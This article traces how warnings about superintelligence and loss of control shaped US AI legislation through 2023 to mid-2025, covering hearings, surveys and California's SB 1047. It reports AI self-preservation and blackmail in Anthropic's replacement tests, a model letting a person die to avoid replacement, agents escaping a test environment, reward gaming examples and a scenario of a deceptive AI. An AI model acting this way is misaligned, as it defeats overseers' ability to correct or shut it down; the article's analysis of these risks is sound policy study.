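# Warnings about superintelligence and loss of control in the 2025 push for US AI legislation

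## What the warnings say and how a US bill becomes law

In 2025 members of the US Congress and of several state legislatures cited warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may become so capable that people lose control of it. AI researchers had given such warnings for years, and many of them signed open letters on the subject in 2023. Some members of Congress were repeating the warnings by 2024, and in 2025 they came up again in hearings and in the text of some bills. Whether they changed what legislatures did is hard to establish, because the same legislators were also dealing with child safety, competition with China, disputes over states' rights and real incidents in the same period.

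### Four terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might do a decade of the world's cancer research in a few weeks and be just as far ahead of people in law, strategy and persuasion. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is much broader than the researchers' meaning.

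Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, so a firm could use the same system for its accounts and its software. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. There is no agreed threshold, as a bipartisan Senate working group acknowledged in a 2024 statement quoted by Wasil and Durgin (2024) in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. This is a problem for anyone drafting a statute, because a court has to be able to tell which systems it covers.

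Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. One example would be an AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers abroad and keeps running after its developer switches off the original. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "no clear path to regaining control" in its definition. By that standard, a system that misbehaves until an engineer unplugs it is a safety failure but not a loss of control.

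Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths or very large damage. Each law sets its own threshold, and so do researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. A terrorist group's release of an engineered virus made with a chatbot's help would qualify, but nobody would have lost control of the AI, because it did what its user asked. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat accidents and misuse as one route to disaster and AI with goals of its own as another. A legislator can therefore vote for a bill on catastrophic risk without holding any view about superintelligence.

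### The argument for loss of control

The argument starts from how developers make these systems. An engineer who writes tax software specifies its behaviour line by line and can look up the line that caused a mistake. Developers of a large AI model instead set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, feed it data, score its outputs, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers to raise the scores. They choose the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour, and researchers can so far explain only parts of it.

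A score stands in for what the developers want, and a system can earn it without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, though he criticizes the argument. One simulated agent had a badly chosen reward, for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, in a setting where collecting keys was part of doing well. In new surroundings full of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Its reward was fine, but it had learned a goal that only coincided with success in training.

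A person could quickly fix either of these toy cases, but might not be able to do so with a much more capable system. A system will achieve less of almost any goal if somebody switches it off or rewrites that goal. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its goal intact are therefore useful steps towards very different ends, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system needs neither malice nor consciousness to act this way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that a goal which implies the system's own continuation is "equivalent to a survival objective", in testimony that Wasil and Durgin reproduce. Such a system would also have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

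The last step in the argument is that developers, who can check the work of a system less capable than they are, could not fully follow the work of a more capable one. No method yet offers proof that such a system will stay correctable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported. (Alignment is the work of making a system's goals match what people intend.) Many versions of the argument add that if AI systems do the research that improves AI, the gap between them and their overseers could open too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that called this "a real risk".

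Few people on either side claim to have a proven safeguard. They disagree mostly about whether an AI system would seize power because power is useful to it. Thorstad grants that power would help an agent reach many goals, but argues that it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The conclusion follows only if an AI system is almost wholly indifferent to such things, and he thinks a system with a slightly wrong goal would be far from that indifferent.

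The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will misread their instructions so crudely. When he put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its response rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. Swoboda and colleagues quote an interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly says she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

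Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do seems right, and it undermines the quick versions of the argument. The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a model can give the answer people expect. The worry is about how a far more capable system would act over long tasks, after training that rewarded something slightly different from what its developers wanted. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems will seek catastrophic degrees of power. That leaves open whether they will, and legislators have to decide what to do in the meantime.

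Other critics object less to the scenario's plausibility than to the effects of discussing it. They say that such talk draws attention from harm AI already does, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy, and that technology companies benefit from keeping the conversation on the future. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI risk advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, reply that nobody has shown that such talk causes the hype and investment critics blame on it. The claim about attention can be partly checked in a legislature by looking at whether bills on extreme risks displace bills on present harms or advance alongside them.

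### How many AI researchers share the worry

The share of AI researchers who say they worry about existential risk depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of the field. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. In response to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Adding every category related to existential risk, such as superintelligent systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, brings the total to at most 12%.

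An open question about worries doesn't produce probabilities, so a median estimate has to come from an older survey. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. Researchers still use these answers as the benchmark. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the estimates of 241 AI models.

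The figure is uncertain. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because the second is higher even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming the mechanism evidently made disaster seem more likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, maintains in its methodology *FAQ* that the survey is more robust than critics think.

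The two surveys are compatible because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. A senator and a lobbyist may therefore both be quoting accurately when the senator says that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, and the lobbyist says that 3% of them rank it as their top concern.

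Both surveys also predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed since. In 2023, 35% of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend. For comparison, the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023.

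### From discussion draft to law

A federal bill begins as text in a legislator's office. Some sponsors first publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they commit to the wording. Congress cannot vote on a discussion draft. To formally introduce a bill, a member files it in the House or the Senate, where it gets a number and goes to one or more committees. This takes the sponsor little effort. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and only about 2% become law under their own number. Bills that have not passed by the end of the two years expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

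Most bills get no further than committee. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and answer questions, and researchers' warnings most often enter the official record this way. A hearing does not require a bill, and many hearings never lead to one. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee amends it and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. A simple majority can pass a bill in either chamber, but ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can block most bills. Both chambers must approve identical text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Because so few bills pass this way, sponsors often try to attach their proposals to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

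Budget reconciliation is the main way around the 60-vote requirement. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit, and the Senate can then pass the resulting bill by simple majority after limited debate. The bill's contents have to be budgetary. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or an effect that is "merely incidental" to its purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. To pass this way, a regulatory policy has to be tied to federal money, as the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws was.

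States can regulate AI without waiting for Congress. The Constitution leaves them general authority over health, safety and commerce within their borders, unless federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Most state legislatures pass ordinary bills by simple majority, and one party often holds both chambers and the governor's office. A large state's laws can also affect AI products well beyond its borders, because an AI company will seldom build a separate model for California. When Congress does nothing, the rules come from the states, and companies that dislike them have a reason to ask Congress for preemption.

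### What a warning can change

A warning can change four things in a legislature: what members say, which subjects they take up, what their bills contain and what becomes law. What members say is the easiest to change and the easiest to find in the record. Taking up a subject means using scarce time on a hearing or a bill. A bill's contents need to be read separately from the speeches about it, because a sponsor may talk of human extinction and then propose only that companies file reports. Changing the law is hardest, and provisions that are enacted have often been weakened considerably by then.

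Agenda setting is political scientists' term for how some problems, and not others, get legislators' attention. In John Kingdon's well-known account, a proposal moves when people in government see a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the political mood allows action, all at the same time. Warnings mainly affect whether people in government see a problem. So do focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem up the agenda. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did this for reactor safety in 1979. A possible focusing event for AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Public alarm has grown since then, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in September 2026.

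All this makes it risky to conclude that a warning influenced a bill because it came first. Suppose researchers publish a warning in May and a senator who quotes it introduces a bill in September. The warning may have persuaded the senator, but a striking new AI model may have prompted both of them. Committees choose their witnesses, so the senator may also have wanted the bill already and looked for scientists to support it. Or an advocacy group may have organised the warning and helped with the bill, in which case its access to the senator's office could matter more than what the scientists wrote. Crediting the warning requires some idea of what the senator would have done without it. Field experiments provide that comparison directly by sending a message to some legislators, chosen at random, and not to others. For a single bill, the evidence is usually weaker and consists of what the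 sponsor said before the warning came out and whether the warning's particular wording appears in the bill.

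## The warnings reach Congress and California, 2023 and 2024

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 gave legislators short, quotable warnings about losing control of AI. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described the labs as caught in an "out-of-control race" and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. Despite the letter's broad title, the pause would have let products already on the market and nearly all AI research continue, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

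More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it a week later. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio's signature gave the letter scientific credibility, and Mila, his research institute, announced that he had signed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The other appeal, published on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did Stuart Russell and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did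 not sign it. One member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, also signed, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

Companies could sign the sentence much more easily than the letter because it didn't require them to do anything. It therefore drew an impressive list of names, but a senator alarmed by the list still didn't know what to put in a bill.

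### The Senate hearings of 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held its first hearing on the new chatbots on 16 May 2023, between the two appeals. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Blumenthal quoted an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman accepted this reading and answered about jobs, according to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

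Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, objected that Altman's worst fear was not about jobs and that Altman had not told the senators what it was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed a statement about it.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the most direct question about mass death. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. He also wanted independent audits and a set of tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law would define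 the models it covered, Altman answered that the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train them, but that he would prefer to list dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents.

Several senators liked the idea of a licence. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared it to the permission companies need to build a nuclear power plant. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that anyone could design a scheme for such a broad technology, but agreed with Altman that AGI would justify one. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

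Hawley brought up the pause letter near the end of the hearing, after listing the harms that worried him: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. He asked whether the signatories were right. Marcus, who had signed, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and wanted to hold back the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies, arguing that agencies usually end up under the influence of the industries they regulate. The full title of his office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), also mentions election integrity and company liability. The letter had entered the record, but no senator at the hearing endorsed the pause it requested.

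In May, Blumenthal had taken talk of superhuman AI to be about employment. At the next hearing with AI scientists, on 25 July, he opened by speaking of "potentially even human extinction" and of an AI system that resists "any turning off", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), a separate volume under the same title. He later said superhuman AI could, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. Senator Blumenthal's office gave "Autonomous & Rogue AI" its own heading in its summary of the day.

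The three witnesses agreed that the danger was serious but stressed different parts of it:

- Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making such weapons, though unreliably. He expected a substantial risk that they could fill in all of them within two or three years. He asked for secure supply chains, mandatory safety tests before release, and money for the science of testing.
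- Bengio spoke of "loss of control of superhuman AIs". He thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and wanted licences, far more safety research, and a network of secure laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI. By his own calculation, good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely.
- Russell recalled that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. He supported an agency and licensing, and added a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Regulators would also recall systems that broke the rules, which he thought would push companies to understand what they were building.

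Russell (2023) said in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that he had spent a decade studying how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. The senators' questions ranged much more widely. Blumenthal opened the questioning by asking about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, and asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and low-paid Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI. For him, "the true nightmare" was AI controlled by a few corporations and governments.

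Blumenthal is probably the best example from 2023 of a warning changing what a senator said. In July he told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced people's nightmares, and he repeated their scenarios and their language. But the testimony may not account for all of the change since the May hearing. He had already spoken privately with Altman by then, and towards the end of that hearing he remarked that more dangerous systems might be closer than many people appreciated. He was also alarmed in July because people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary". He still did not support the pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he told the July witnesses, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

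### From hearings to frameworks

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a joint framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023. A framework summarises what a bill might contain and comes before a discussion draft. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the framework's five parts as licensing by an independent body, legal liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

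Licensing was the part of the framework closest to what the scientists had asked for. According to AGORA's copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, it would have applied to companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4. Licence holders would have had to test models before release and report incidents. However, the framework did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, and it used the phrase "safety brakes" differently from Blumenthal, who had asked about them in July as a way of stopping an AI model that spread like a virus. In the framework, the phrase came under consumer protection and meant telling people when AI was making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review.

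The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* records that the subcommittee met again on 12 September to discuss legislation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing for the most advanced models. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn the full framework into a bill before that Congress ended, and their next joint proposal on advanced AI came in September 2025.

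Separately, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings with executives, researchers and advocates between September and December 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risk. Schumer told the participants that some developers were aiming for an AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god", and asked for specific policies to avert "potential doomsday scenarios". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes his remarks without naming him. Among the participants, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on the dangers of superintelligence, argued for international limits on AI development. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought the doomsday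 scenarios were far-fetched and that heavy regulation was a more immediate danger.

Very little of that meeting made it into the road map that Schumer's group published in May 2024. Roll Call found a single mention of existential risk in the road map and its supporting documents, a note that some participants were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The road map went slightly further than that finding suggests. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin reproduce, the group also asked Senate committees to assess how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, and then to develop policy on that basis. But it left that work to the committees, with no deadline and no draft text.

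In April 2024 four other senators had proposed a narrower framework, limited to extreme risks. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. They wanted a federal agency or coordinating body to oversee "only the very largest and most advanced models" and guard against their use in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. They cited experts "from across the U.S. government, industry, and academia", but named none in the passage Wasil and Durgin quote. The danger they described there was misuse of AI by foreign adversaries, terrorists and other people, and the framework addressed catastrophic risk rather than loss of control.

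Two House Democrats relied more openly on the scientists. Don Beyer of Virginia said he took human extinction seriously because of Hinton, and argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too large to ignore. Lieu and Sara Jacobs of California put a requirement in the annual defence bill that a person take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Lieu was less sure what to do about chemical and biological weapons, and told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data".

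On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing with people who had left the AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that AGI might arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AGI, which people outside the industry often failed to grasp. The witnesses asked for whistleblower protections, more openness from companies and independent testing. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, focused more on how companies build and evaluate their current systems.

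Blumenthal, whom *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes, opened that hearing by describing AGI as "very far from science fiction" and cited a prediction that it was one to three years away. Insiders added firsthand evidence, which the 2023 appeals lacked. Saunders could estimate when AGI might come, as an academic could, but he could also describe weak security he had seen at OpenAI. Congress could act on that kind of evidence, for instance by protecting employees who report it, even if it was unsure about forecasts of superintelligence.

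### What the 118th Congress passed

Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced more than 150 bills on AI, and none became law as a stand-alone bill. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) gives this usual count and credits it to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. The total depends on how much a bill must concern AI to be counted. Congress did enact AI provisions inside larger laws. The defence act of December 2024, for example, contained a version of the nuclear safeguard, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

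Romney had predicted slow progress on his own proposal. "We move as slow as molasses," he told Roll Call, especially in an election year. He and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. They introduced it in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired.

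Many bills failed in Congress for many reasons, so the federal record cannot show how much support a law on catastrophic risk would have had in a legislature that was passing AI laws. Amy Klobuchar's bills against deceptive AI in elections got through committee in 2024 but never reached a vote of the full Senate, although the harm was familiar and senators had raised it at every hearing. Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law, which both parties said they wanted. Meanwhile, some of the affected companies were lobbying. IBM, which opposed licensing, spent $5.6 million in 2023 lobbying Congress on AI and other issues.

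### SB 1047, the first full test

California's legislature was passing AI laws. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. One of its three sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. (In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and works for its passage.)

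The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Altman had called this kind of computing threshold the easiest option, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number of operations for its reporting rules. The bill also covered expensive modifications of such models. No publicly known model clearly exceeded the threshold at the time, so the rules were aimed at the next generation.

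Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write and publish a safety plan, and make sure that it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and employees who raised concerns would have had legal protection.

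The definition of critical harm put part of the researchers' warning into legal language. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered damage on the same scale by an AI model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. That last category came close to describing loss of control, but a court would have needed to establish only what the model did, how little supervision it had and how much damage followed, not whether it was superintelligent or had goals of its own.

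AI scientists were divided over the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and in an August letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database had helped start the modern boom in AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

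The companies were divided too. Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it, even though Altman had signed the extinction statement, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The year before, Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could revoke a developer's licence, whereas SB 1047 did not require licences. OpenAI's preference for one national rule may have been sincere, but by August 2024 it was clear that Congress would not pass one soon.

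The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August Wiener weakened it to answer critics. He dropped a planned state agency and criminal penalties for false statements to regulators, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9.

Li argued against the bill in Fortune that August. She said that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and adapt. University researchers depend on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

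The clearest criticism that the bill rested on speculation came from Congress. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on its science committee, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They thought it focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while neglecting demonstrated risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

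Wiener replied that the bill would require the largest developers to carry out safety tests they had already publicly promised, and that a legislature could deal with present and future harms at once. He pointed out that developers could already be sued for negligence if their products caused harm, and he had amended the shutdown rule so that it did not cover copies outside a developer's control. He said he would have preferred a federal law but saw no sign that Congress would pass one. Bengio also answered Li in Fortune, defending the bill as a modest precaution.

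The critics were right that no AI model had caused anything like a critical harm. That is a weaker objection to a safety test than to a ban, because a test is meant to find out whether the danger is real before anyone gets hurt. The evidence also changed during the debate. In September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, OpenAI raised its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from low to medium for its new model, o1. Medium was the second-lowest of four levels, and OpenAI considered the model safe to release. Li's point about downloadable models was harder to answer, because a developer cannot recall or monitor a model that thousands of people have copied, and reasonable care might in practice mean not releasing it.

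Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, though he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based more closely on evidence of what AI systems could do.

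The first part of this is a reasonable criticism of any computing threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The second part fits some harms better than others. The setting matters a great deal for a system that screens job applicants, but a model that can help someone design a virus is dangerous regardless of the use its developer sold it for. Newsom had also worried in public that month about a chilling effect on an industry central to California's economy, and outsiders cannot tell how much that concern influenced the veto.

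In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data. In California, at least, the bill on extreme risks had not crowded out bills on present harms. The Assembly had passed the vetoed bill with 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds needed in each house for an override. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years and did not try to. Newsom asked Li and two other academics to help develop a better-founded approach, and their report became the starting point for SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025.

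## From competition with China to superintelligence, January to June 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Government Technology reported that experts had expected this. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting rules on the largest models. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve this, and directed agencies to find and undo anything from the Biden order that hindered it. It did not mention accidents, misuse or loss of control.

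Vice President JD Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was about AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). He refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

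The new policy drew much of its support from fear of China. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled ChatGPT, which suggested that the American lead was small. Safety tests seemed to give China time to catch up, so a legislator who wanted to require them now had to explain why China would not benefit.

### What kept the warnings in view

The first International AI Safety Report, written by roughly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out on 29 January, between Trump's order and Vance's speech. It found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause loss of control, but wide disagreement about how likely it was in the next several years. It was the most thorough review of the evidence available to Congress, but nobody mentioned it at the main House hearing on advanced AI that June.

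*AI 2027*, a much more dramatic document published on 3 April, did reach the vice president. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described an American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and has to decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival close behind. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to a system that people can monitor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were trying to predict events, not recommend a course. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), published the same day as *AI 2027*, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, urged policymakers to absorb the forecast.

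*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, not a certainty, so its title made the forecast sound more definite than it was. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That difference was hardly large enough to reassure anyone who found the scenario plausible.

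Vance discussed the subject in Rome in May with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. Douthat had introduced his previous guest, Kokotajlo, as a "herald of the apocalypse". Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was "worried about this stuff". His own examples were teenagers who form attachments to chatbots, the collapse of cybersecurity, and AI attacks on communications in space, but he was fairly relaxed about jobs.

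Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China).

This is the reasoning that leads to disaster in the scenario's "race" ending, so the scenario may not have persuaded Vance. But in May he treated a pause as a question without an obvious answer, after brushing safety aside in February. The interview is good evidence that he knew the argument but weak evidence that it influenced policy, since his interviewer raised the subject and Vance promised nothing.

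Anthropic's safety tests gave legislators a more concrete example to cite. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, described one test at the June hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Researchers had Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the executive replaced it.

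Later research by Anthropic found that models from all the major companies resorted to deception, blackmail or corporate espionage in some experiments, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. In one scenario, a model sometimes let a person die when doing so would prevent its replacement.

In 2023 scientists could only argue that a capable system would have reasons to resist being switched off. Now they had examples, though artificial ones, because the researchers had invented the threat and supplied the compromising emails. Clark told the committee that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. The tests showed that current models can choose blackmail when the situation encourages it, but not how a model would behave in ordinary work or whether it could defeat a real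 attempt to shut it down.

### The hearing of 25 June

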